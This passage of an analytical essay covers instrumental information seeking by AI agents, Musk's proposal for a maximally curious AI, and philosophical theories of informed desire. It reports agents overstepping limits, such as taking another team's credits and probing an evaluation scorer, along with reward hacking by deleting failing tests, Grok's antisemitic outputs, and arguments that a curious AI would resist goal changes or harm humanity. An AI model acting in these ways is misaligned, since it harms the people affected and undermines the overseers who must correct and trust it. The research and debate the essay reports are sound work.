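Agents used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The rules allowed it in 18 of those runs, so 5.1% isn't quite a rate of rule-breaking. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising use of the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. When that route was blocked, agents usually had to choose between taking the shortcut and leaving the task unfinished. Telling agents that the stakes were critical made no difference.

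The comparison between F and G is the most directly relevant to the theory. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't. It was permitted in both, so respect for rules can't explain the difference.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and the tasks about cloud credits, the maintenance pause and the machine shutdown accounted for 84.9%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never used a shortcut in 168 runs each. In one pair of runs with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The shortcut was equally useful to both models. Their different behavior fits Thorstad's objection that what an agent does to reach a goal depends on what else it values, although here the other "values" may only be trained responses to rules.

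Ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had AI models review the records of all 86 and confirmed that the agent took a shortcut in 83. In 69 of those, the agent had opened a policy or another document that set out the limits before it acted. Opening a document doesn't prove that a model took in its contents, but these agents had access to the relevant information and took the shortcuts anyway.

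Agents used shortcuts less often when they were given the information again. A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official route blocked. Agents used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they were reminded to report obstacles instead of breaking policy. Stating the specific rule in the prompt had the same effect, as did giving agents an approved way to report that they were stuck. The samples are small, and the change in conduct doesn't require any change in what the models value.

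### Reinforcement learning and instrumental answers

Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce such behaviour, because it rewards a model for results. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied a common form of it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the correct one or running code against tests, and the model receives a reward if the answer passes.

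They compared 16 checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. One was saved after the model had learned to imitate sample answers, one after it had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and thirteen at different points during RLVR. The last was the finished model. Each version answered the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a test that covers evading shutdown, hacking computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and deception. This test has no category for information gathering either, though hacking can be a way to get information.

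GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. The proportion of instrumental answers was 25.0% after the imitation stage, 38.2% after the training on pairs, and 46.1% at step 200 of RLVR. Well over half of this rise happened before RLVR began. The proportion then fell to 22.4% at step 800 and 11.8% in the finished model.

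Between the imitation stage and the finished model, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and three started. Average scores also fell, and the p-values for that drop differ between the paper's abstract and body, but all are below 0.05. The score for a larger model from the same family fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only that model's first and last versions.

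The ratings are uncertain. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on whether an answer was instrumental 69% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time at step 200. If both judges had labelled 46% of the answers instrumental at random, they would have agreed about 50% of the time, so the height of the peak may depend as much on the judge as on the model. The judges agreed on 88% of the finished model's answers. If both had labelled answers instrumental at random at GPT-4o's rate of 11.8%, they would still have agreed about 79% of the time, because both would have labelled most answers not instrumental.

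Each answer also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Reasoning models often write more as reinforcement learning goes on. If OLMo-3 did, the limit could have cut off more of its answers later in training and lowered their scores for a reason unrelated to instrumental behaviour.

Even an accurate judge could rate only what the model wrote. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a lower score could mean that the model reasons less about deception or only that it expresses such reasoning less often. Their results are evidence against the idea that any kind of reinforcement learning makes a model steadily more instrumental. They don't show what would happen if the training tasks rewarded looking things up. Training with a maths checker gives a model little reason to search a file system, but training on long software tasks might.

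### Reasoning, imitation or habit

An agent that reads a file it wasn't asked to read may have worked out that the file would help. If this kind of instrumental reasoning explains information seeking, agents should look more when information is more useful and stop when it can't affect the task, even in unfamiliar settings. The contrast between variants F and G supports this explanation for taking shortcuts, and the effect of extra reasoning in Terminal-Bench supports it for seeking information. But agents in AppWorld almost never used a complete solution that was available to them, so the explanation fits poorly as a general account of current agents.

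Agents may also be imitating their training text, which includes many records of people checking logs and reading manuals, as well as stories about machines that scheme. If so, their behaviour should depend on how closely a situation resembles familiar text, and a change of wording or setting could matter even if the information stayed just as useful. *Instrumental Choices* found that critical stakes and existential framing didn't increase shortcuts, which gives little support to the idea that agents are imitating the stories about scheming machines.

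The file editor provides some evidence for a more ordinary kind of imitation. Some models used solutions less when they had the editor, including one whose extra training from the researchers had not included that tool. Engländer and colleagues suggest that this model learned the pattern in pretraining, but it could also have learned it in its developer's earlier post-training.

The third possibility is that the agents were following habits from post-training. If agents that listed every folder before starting work earned more reward, training would have strengthened that routine, and it could persist in tasks where it served no purpose. An agent with such habits should collect whatever information its routine covers, even if it is useless, and miss useful information outside that routine. Agents did both in these studies, and the AppWorld training shows that changing the training tasks can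 change how an agent responds to unexpected information.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents vary their actions without being curious. They call a system curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and retains what it has learned. For systems whose relevant workings are hidden inside the network, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. A long list of searches can't establish that an agent is curious by this definition, because the definition depends on how the agent chose them.

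All three explanations can be partly true of the same agent. It might open files out of habit and then reason about what to do with their contents. An experiment based on the truck example could help distinguish the explanations. Researchers would place the shipment's location in a file and charge a small fee for opening it. In half the runs they would tell the agent to send the truck to the shipment, and in the other half to send it north regardless of where the shipment was. An agent that reasons about whether the location is useful should pay only in the first half, while one with a fixed habit of reading files would tend to pay in both. To test for imitation, the researchers could keep the fee and payoffs the same but change the setting from a freight office to something that rarely appears in writing about office work.

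### Why the final goal stays unknown

Even if agents passed this test perfectly, that would show only that they look for information to carry out the task the researchers gave them. An agent might pursue that task because it wants to help the user, get a high score, or have its developer keep it in service. It might also have no final goal and carry out tasks because training made it do so. Tarsney's result and the Bayes calculation already suggested that whether an agent looks for information would be weak evidence of which of these kinds of agent it is, and none of these experiments gives a reason to think otherwise.

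METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents involved in a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer for their evaluation worked, rather than to steal the answers. This finding describes the agents' immediate aim. It does not establish whether they valued a high score for its own sake or for some further purpose, because knowing how the scorer worked would be equally useful in either case.

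According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened such misbehaviour, and whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The answers could narrow down an agent's values more than another list of its searches would, especially if the circumstances set one possible goal against another. The blocked tasks in *Instrumental Choices* set goals against each other to some extent. GPT-5.5 reported the missing credits and accepted an unfinished task, which is evidence that it didn't simply want to complete the task by any means. It may have cared about the other team, or its training may have rewarded obedience to finance rules.

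## The proposal to build a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk has proposed building an AI that seeks to understand the world for its own sake, unlike the agents discussed so far, which looked for information because it helped with something else or because training had made it a habit. He described the idea in July 2023, when he launched xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, and he was still defending it in October 2026. Under the improvement claim, information improves a system whatever its initial goals. Musk would instead give the system a particular goal from the start, and he expects that goal to make it treat people well.

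### From curiosity to the survival of humanity

Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reported an early version of the argument, from an audio discussion on Twitter. Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than humanity. His argument is roughly this:

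1. The AI's final goal is to understand the universe.
2. For an AI with this goal, a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without it.
3. Therefore, the AI will preserve humanity.

Musk proposed a maximally curious AI as an alternative to programming morality into an AI. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes his reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk thought that anyone programming morality would have to decide whose morality to use, and that a system with a detailed concept of good behaviour might switch to doing the opposite.

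Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists and is curious, so it would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also want to know what becomes of humanity. Patel asked why it wouldn't prefer to make something even more interesting out of the same atoms. Musk answered that getting rid of people would allow only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all of them alike, and would lose the information associated with humanity.

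His latest statement is similar. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of an interview broadcast on 20 October 2026, includes his claim that a society living on several planets would be far more informative than a dead universe. He also expects people to lose the ability to give orders to a system a thousand or a million times more capable than they are. He compares their future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whose daily lives people mostly leave alone.

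The comparison shows that a species can be preserved and still fare badly. Chimpanzees are endangered, and people have used them in medical experiments. The reserves also exist partly because some people care about chimpanzees, which is a different motive from wanting to learn about them.

Musk told Patel that these were only probabilities, and The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes him describing the idea as his intuition. He also doesn't always rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, and in an interview transcribed by the website Cockatoo, he says developers should try to make AI care about humanity and want people to be happy. An AI that really wanted people to be happy would have a reason to protect them even if it found them dull. His proposal is distinctive because it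 treats curiosity as enough, or nearly enough.

The second premise compares humanity only with its absence, but a superintelligence could compare humanity with anything else it might do with the planet. The conclusion therefore also requires that none of those alternatives would interest the AI more. Musk tries to supply this missing premise with his remark about identical robots.

### The separate claim about lying

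Musk also argues that developers should never teach an AI to lie. His usual example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take astronauts to a monolith without letting them learn about it, and in Musk's reading, it concluded that it had to deliver them dead. He thinks an AI forced to assert things it doesn't believe, or to accept contradictory axioms, could go insane and do terrible things.

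This claim could be true even if the argument from curiosity fails. An AI whose only goal was to deliver parcels might still become dangerous if its training rewarded it for lying. An AI could also be entirely honest and have no interest in keeping anyone alive.

HAL's story supports a narrower lesson than the one Musk draws from it. HAL's orders were in tension, but neither required it to believe a contradiction, and it found a plan that satisfied both. It might have done no harm if its designers had ranked the orders or given it a way to report the conflict. In *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models broke fewer rules when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, although the test was small and did not involve lying.

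Refusing to answer is also different from lying, because an assistant that openly declines to explain how to make a nerve agent has said nothing false. Musk's warning is a reason not to reward false statements, but it doesn't justify removing refusals.

Patel pointed out that politics is a small part of the problem. Developers now use much of their computing power to train models to solve problems, and a model can earn a reward by cheating, for instance by deleting the test its code is failing. Musk answered that reality is the best check, since a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about the physics and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk eventually proposed building tools that trace mistakes and attempted deception inside the network. Building them may be a good plan, but they would be just as useful for an AI with no curiosity.

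Curiosity could give an AI a reason to lie. Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers about the purpose of an experiment, because people behave differently when they know what is being tested. An AI that wanted above all to learn how people behave would have the same reason to mislead them. Curiosity is a separate trait from honesty, so a developer who wanted an AI to have both would have to train for both.

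### Agents that want only information

Theorists had already defined agents with almost exactly the goal Musk proposes. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that aims to explore its world completely instead of collecting rewards. It is a mathematical ideal, like the perfectly rational agents in Good's theorem, and nobody could run it in full on a real computer. But researchers can use it to work out what pure curiosity would lead an agent to do.

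Orseau explains the appeal of knowledge-seeking agents in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). An agent that wants reward may take control of its own inputs and feed itself the signal it likes. An agent that wants knowledge gains nothing by doing this, because it already knows whatever it would feed itself. Ring and Orseau had earlier compared the two kinds of agent on this point. A reward-seeking agent also has to divide its time between collecting known rewards and looking for better ones. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this tradeoff, because exploring is its whole goal.

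In unpredictable worlds, the 2011 agent could mistake noise for information and stare at television static forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed this by changing what the agent tries to maximise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the older design entropy-seeking and the newer one information-seeking. Roughly, an entropy-seeking agent seeks observations it couldn't have predicted, while an information-seeking agent seeks observations that change its beliefs about what kind of world it is in.

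The change in beliefs has a precise measure called information gain. Let w(h) be the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis h before it makes an observation, and w(h | r) the probability it gives to h after seeing the result r. The information gained from r is

Σ_h w(h | r) × log₂ [w(h | r) / w(h)].

The expected information gain is the average of this over the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The unit is the bit, which is the amount an agent gains by learning which of two equally likely hypotheses is true.

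Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair. It can't predict any toss, but no toss changes what it believes about the coin. The probabilities before and after a toss are equal, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0, and the gain is 0 bits per toss.

A second coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. If the first toss is heads, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The gain is

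0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Tails would give the same gain but shift the agent's belief in the other direction. On later tosses the expected gain shrinks, because the agent already has a good idea of which way the coin leans. The table compares the expected gain with the average unpredictability of each toss, which an entropy-seeking agent would seek instead.

| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | In the long run |
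|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, unpredictability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Biased coin, unpredictability | 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | falls to 0.47 |
| Fair coin, information gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased coin, information gain | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.12 | falls to 0 |

An entropy-seeking agent would end up tossing the fair coin forever. An information-seeking agent would toss the biased coin instead, which is much closer to what people mean by curiosity. But it can expect to gain at most 1 bit from the biased coin, because it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty. After three tosses it can expect to have gained about 0.86 bits, which leaves little more to learn.

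### Why curiosity doesn't protect what it studies

Now suppose the agent can cut the biased coin open, which shows which way it leans but destroys it. Cutting yields 1 bit and a toss yields about 0.53. If the agent has a thousand such coins and time for only a thousand actions, it will cut them all open, gaining 1,000 bits rather than the roughly 531 it would get from tossing each coin once. With unlimited time, it could learn as much by tossing. Whether a coin survives affects information gain only if the agent could still learn something from it.

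Humanity is much more complicated than a coin and would take far longer to learn. It also keeps changing, which is the best reply Musk could make. Suppose someone secretly resets the coin's bias every night. An agent that wants to know each day's bias can gain up to 1 bit a day for as long as the coin lasts. If it cut the coin open, it would lose the information from all later days. An AI that wanted to follow human history in detail would have a similar reason to let history continue.

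But this depends on what the AI wants to know. If the agent knows that the bias is reset at random, and only wants to know how the setup works, then each new bias is noise to it, like the tosses of the fair coin. Musk's phrase "understand the universe" could describe either kind of curiosity. An AI that wanted to know the laws of physics might need nothing from humanity. His argument works only if the AI also cares about particular facts, such as who will be living on Mars in 300 years and what they will argue about.

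Orseau and colleagues also prove that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. This suggests some caution about closing off future discoveries, which could lead an agent to spare a library it hadn't read. However, the extinction of humanity wouldn't be a trap for an AI that still had a galaxy to explore. They also prove that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. An AI that could do this for human history might learn how humanity would have developed without letting it develop. No real system will match the ideal agent, but one that was bad at such predictions would have more reason to run experiments.

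### The danger of trying everything

Experiments can do irreversible damage. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about reward-seeking agents that explore very thoroughly. These agents are guaranteed, in any world a computer could simulate, to end up acting as well as possible from whatever situation they are in. If the agent's actual world offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every event will either happen or become inaccessible. The agent will therefore eventually be either destroyed or so limited that it could no longer destroy itself.

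The proof has three main steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a certain number of times and then gives it up for good. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but where one more try would bring maximal reward forever.
2. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it can't ignore the possibility. As long as the opportunity keeps arising, it must keep trying.
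3. If each try has at least a probability ε of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it through n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero.

If each try carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of the event, the chance of avoiding it is about 37% after 1,000 tries and less than 0.005% after 10,000. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a possibility he never ruled out because he never tested it.

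The theorem applies to any event, including a disaster for people, so the agent would eventually cause such a disaster unless something put it permanently out of reach. The proof depends on the promise of reward, which Orseau's agents don't seek, so it doesn't settle what they would do. But it does show that requiring an agent to test everything can be dangerous even when the agent has no hostile aim. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the likely benefit no longer justifies the risk, but an agent can make that judgement only if it values something besides learning.

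They also propose a safer design called Mentee, which lets a mentor, possibly a human, do its exploring. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. Its safety depends on having a mentor who can be trusted not to cause whatever disaster people are worried about, and the same would be true of a curious AI built this way.

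### What else might interest a curious AI

Alexander's main objection is that scientific curiosity rarely benefits the creatures being studied. Many researchers study fruit flies, usually to the flies' harm. An AI that found people fascinating might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might build a happy society, learn all it could from it and lose interest. Or it might dissect a few thousand people to find the basic principles and then run simulations. Shin makes a similar point with a short story by Harlan Ellison, in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

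Alexander also asks whether an AI might prefer intelligent lizard-people, especially after a thousand years of studying humans. Musk's reply about robots doesn't answer this. He is right that an AI would learn little from another identical robot, since a copy of something it already understands provides no new information. But a new intelligent species would not be a copy, and the AI might learn more from it than from another million humans.

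Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to this proposal in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. They argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people aren't an efficient means of finding or producing truths. The AI could use a city's land and energy for laboratories or computers instead. It might have something to learn from the people there, but it would leave the city alone only as long as it expected to learn more from the city than from anything it could replace it with.

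Musk could reply that Earth is tiny. An AI with billions of lifeless planets to work on might never need this one, and it would lose more than it gained by destroying the only known civilisation for a little more rock. This is his best argument, because it requires only that people be unusual and take few resources to keep, not that they be the most interesting thing an AI could make. But an AI built on Earth would start with Earth's resources, and might have used many of them before it reached any other planet. Neither side estimates how much an AI could learn from humanity or how many resources preserving it would take, so the dispute can't be settled by calculation.

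A curious AI also has a reason to be cautious about letting humanity die out, even if people don't seem interesting now. It can't know in advance which facts will matter to it later, and some facts about humanity would be lost forever. It would do well to keep access to them, at least early on. But it could save much of the information without keeping anyone alive, by scanning people's brains, storing samples of their DNA and copying every library.

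Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since around 1990, shares some of Musk's optimism. In his theory, an agent finds data interesting while it is getting better at predicting or compressing them. Pure noise and familiar patterns are both boring because the agent can't get any better at predicting them. He has argued in talks and interviews that curious AIs would be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least until they fully understood them. After that, he expects the AIs would be interested mostly in other AIs.

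On Schmidhuber's view, people would be safe for a period, which might be long because biology and history contain a great deal to learn. His view also allows that the AI's interest could run out, as his theory of curiosity would predict. People might be safer if a powerful AI found them boring, because it would have no reason to experiment on them. But they would be safe only if the AI didn't want what they need to live on. Otherwise it could harm them without being interested in them, as builders often kill ants when they clear a site.

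A developer could try to avoid these problems by training an AI to find the same things interesting as humans do. Human curiosity favours stories, conflicts and other people, so an AI that shared it would be more likely to stay interested in humanity. But the developer would then have to specify a large and messy set of human preferences, which is much the same difficulty that curiosity was supposed to avoid. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) takes the opposite approach and calls for translating aims such as curiosity, surprise and interest into objectives that a computer can calculate and that aren't centred on humans. Such objectives could be useful for science, but they would give humans no special protection.

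### Whether training could produce the right kind of curiosity

All of this assumes that someone could build a maximally curious AI, which Alexander doubts. Developers can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals would lead to the same rewarded behaviour. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, in which case it would prefer an empty solar system because that is the easiest to know completely. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and prevent people from having children because new people would complicate what it is trying to understand.

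His third example is an AI that measures interest by complexity and ends up preferring random noise to people. Orseau and colleagues partly answer this, since their agent doesn't count noise as information. But a mathematical definition that excludes noise doesn't ensure that a trained network will use that definition.

It would also be hard to tell from an AI's behavior whether training had worked. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It*) notes that investigation is essential for predicting and steering the world, so an AI that investigated everything might only be collecting information as a means to other goals. Researchers could test this by offering it information that could not help with any task or raise any score, and seeing whether it would give up anything to get it. Even if it did, it might have learned that people reward AIs for seeming curious.

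Alexander recommends building an AI that follows orders instead. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible and, if it started dissecting people, order it to stop. An AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no such reason to stop, and by Bostrom's argument it would have a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal. This advantage depends on who gives the orders and on whether developers can train obedience more reliably than curiosity. Alexander thinks they don't yet know how to make an AI reliably want anything in particular.

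He also rejects Musk's worry that a system with a detailed concept of good behaviour might start doing the opposite. He argues that if training could reverse a moral goal, it could also reverse curiosity and produce an AI that preferred dull moon rocks to people.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI has not built a maximally curious agent. Grok is a language model that has gone through pretraining and post-training like its competitors, and it also receives written instructions, called a system prompt, before each user's message. In July 2025 one of these instructions told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. In public posts on Musk's social network, X, Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations.

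xAI's public apology a few days later blamed an update to the software around the model, which had been live for about 16 hours. According to xAI, the update brought back old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. xAI said that this had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts, and that it had removed the old code. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

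As Yudkowsky and Soares recount, Musk also tried to fix Grok by adjusting the system prompt, and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. He proposed training new versions on data stripped of material that might contaminate their thinking. Grok sometimes answered as though it were Musk, and xAI eventually told it not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects.

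The instruction about politically incorrect claims lifted a limit on what Grok could say but gave it no new facts, so the episode can't show how learning more affects a system's values. It does show that loosening such a limit doesn't reliably make a model more truthful. Although the instruction required claims to be well substantiated, Grok produced antisemitic ones. But xAI also said that the instructions about tone and engagement, which favored agreeing with the user over accuracy, played a large role. Nobody outside xAI can tell how much each instruction contributed without running the same model on the same posts with each instruction removed in turn.

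The repairs were mostly new restrictions. xAI limited what Grok could look up, and Musk wanted to limit what future versions would read in training. These measures could be consistent with seeking the truth, since a good historian also ignores unreliable sources. But someone has to decide which sources are unreliable. Musk had asked whose morality to program into an AI, and these restrictions raise a similar question about whose judgement of the evidence to use. In the October 2026 interview, he also warned that an AI might absorb the idea that machines will destroy humanity if its training material is full of such stories. This concern is a reason to choose text for its effect on the AI's behaviour, whether or not the text is true.

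Yudkowsky and Soares treat the episode as confirmation that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires its developer intends. It is reasonable evidence for that, at least for the methods xAI was using. But Grok's posts give no reason to think Grok cared about truth at all, so the episode doesn't support their other claim, that an AI that cared about truth above everything else would kill people.

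## The fully informed adviser

Philosophers have an older argument than Musk's that knowledge improves values, and it starts from ordinary mistakes. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons*, imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. If someone tells him what is in the bottle, he will stop wanting to drink it, but he will still want a gin and tonic.

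On this view, a person's reasons for acting depend on their existing motivations, which can include loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as well as desires. A desire gives someone no reason to act if it exists only because of a false belief, or if the act wouldn't satisfy it. Learning the truth about the petrol corrects the man's choice of means without changing his final goal, as the capability claim predicts.

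But Williams thinks deliberation can do more than this. Someone may work towards a change without having properly imagined what it would be like, and lose the desire for it when they do. A couple who have always wanted to live on a remote island might spend one January there and no longer want to. If they had wanted island life for its own sake, knowledge has changed one of their final goals. Perhaps complete knowledge would change many final goals for the better.

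### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) uses this idea to explain what it is for something to be good for a person. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He craves milk because it is familiar, but he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error about how to achieve his goals. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

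Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because their situations differ. In one of his examples, a fully informed person wouldn't want more information, knowing there was none left to get, but might well want his ignorant self to look for some. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about dehydration and his stomach, and Lonnie-Plus's recommendation only reflects those facts.

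Theories like this are popular partly because of how people's desires change in ordinary life. Loeb (1995) observes that when someone's desires change after learning more, the change can seem like progress, and that the information seems responsible for it.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose a woman is averse to carpentry because her parents sneered at manual work, although she no longer shares their opinion. If she keeps reminding herself where the aversion came from and what carpenters actually do, it may fade. The facts work more like a treatment than a proof, because they weaken an association she learned as a child and don't have to show that carpentry is worthwhile.

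Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He took such agents to have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and to try to make their desires fit together. He thought the record of moral argument supported convergence, since people who once disagreed about slavery have come to agree. He accepted that if rational agents would not converge, there would be no moral facts.

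### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turns the informed adviser into a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

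The AI would work out humanity's volition in a similar way. Yudkowsky describes this volition as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes converge and agree. People's wishes would also determine how the AI extrapolated their volition.

The condition about being the people we wish we were requires much more than correcting beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes nobody should kill from hatred, and hopes to grow out of hating anyone. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. But this result depends on Fred already wanting to be less hateful.

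Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is.
- **Muddle** is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

All three weaken the case for action, and they weaken the case for bringing something about more than the case for preventing something. If people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

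He does not promise that the result would be good. He calls it "a real possibility" that only 20% of people would become kinder if they knew more, while the other 80% would vote for a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI proceeds.

In this proposal, the AI uses its knowledge to find out what people would want. Its designers must already have given it the goal of carrying out humanity's volition, because acquiring the knowledge doesn't make it benevolent. Yudkowsky thought choosing a good goal would be easier for them than designing a goal framework that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity.

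### Lives that one adviser can't compare

Lonnie-Plus has an easy job, because a few medical facts settle what Lonnie should drink. Advising someone on how to live is much harder. Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is "unworkable".

To compare two lives fairly, the adviser may need to know what each is like from the inside. Descriptions might not be enough, so suppose the adviser lives one life and then the other. Life in an isolated religious community may feel the way it does partly because its members have never known anything else. An adviser who has already spent forty years in a big city can't have that experience. Reversing the order creates a similar problem, because the adviser would then arrive in the city with memories of religious life that a lifelong city resident wouldn't have.

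Sobel also considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This adviser experiences each life without interference from the others, but must then absorb them all at once. It is hard to predict how anyone would react, or to see why the reaction would be a sound judgement of the lives and not just shock.

The order of the lives could also affect the verdict. An adviser could live ten lives in 3,628,800 different orders, and being fully informed doesn't require any particular one. Railton suggests building up full information from many small changes in belief, whose effects on desire are easier to predict, but he says this works only if the order doesn't matter in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". He also warns that giving people information may disturb the desires it is supposed to reveal.

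Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives examples that make it harder to find a neutral judge. Someone may have to choose between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Each choice would turn them into a different person, with different loves and hates. An adviser with the tastes of either the artist or the business owner will favour that person's life. It is unclear how an adviser with no tastes could prefer either.

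Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". People have little time, poor memories and only one life. A being without those limits might find a human life unbearably narrow and advise against continuing it.

Railton can accept some of this. He allows that several options may be equally good for a person, so the adviser doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. A theory that doesn't settle whether the monastery or the city is better can still imply that Lonnie shouldn't drink the milk. But the improvement claim depends on advice about what to value, where the difficulties are greatest.

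### Why the adviser's verdict should count

Suppose Lonnie-Plus has somehow compared every life and reports that Lonnie should give up his family and study beetles. Lonnie might reasonably ask why he should care. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire-based accounts to the intuition that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. The more Lonnie-Plus's information changes him, the greater the risk that his standards become alien to Lonnie.

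In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked a related question about why better-informed responses should count for more. People trust a witness more if the light was good, because good light helps a witness see what was there. If there are independent facts about what is valuable, full information could help in the same way. But most defenders of these theories say that the adviser's response makes something valuable, rather than detecting a value it already had, so they need another answer. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account of what is good for its own sake either becomes circular or has trouble explaining why it should carry any authority for the person.

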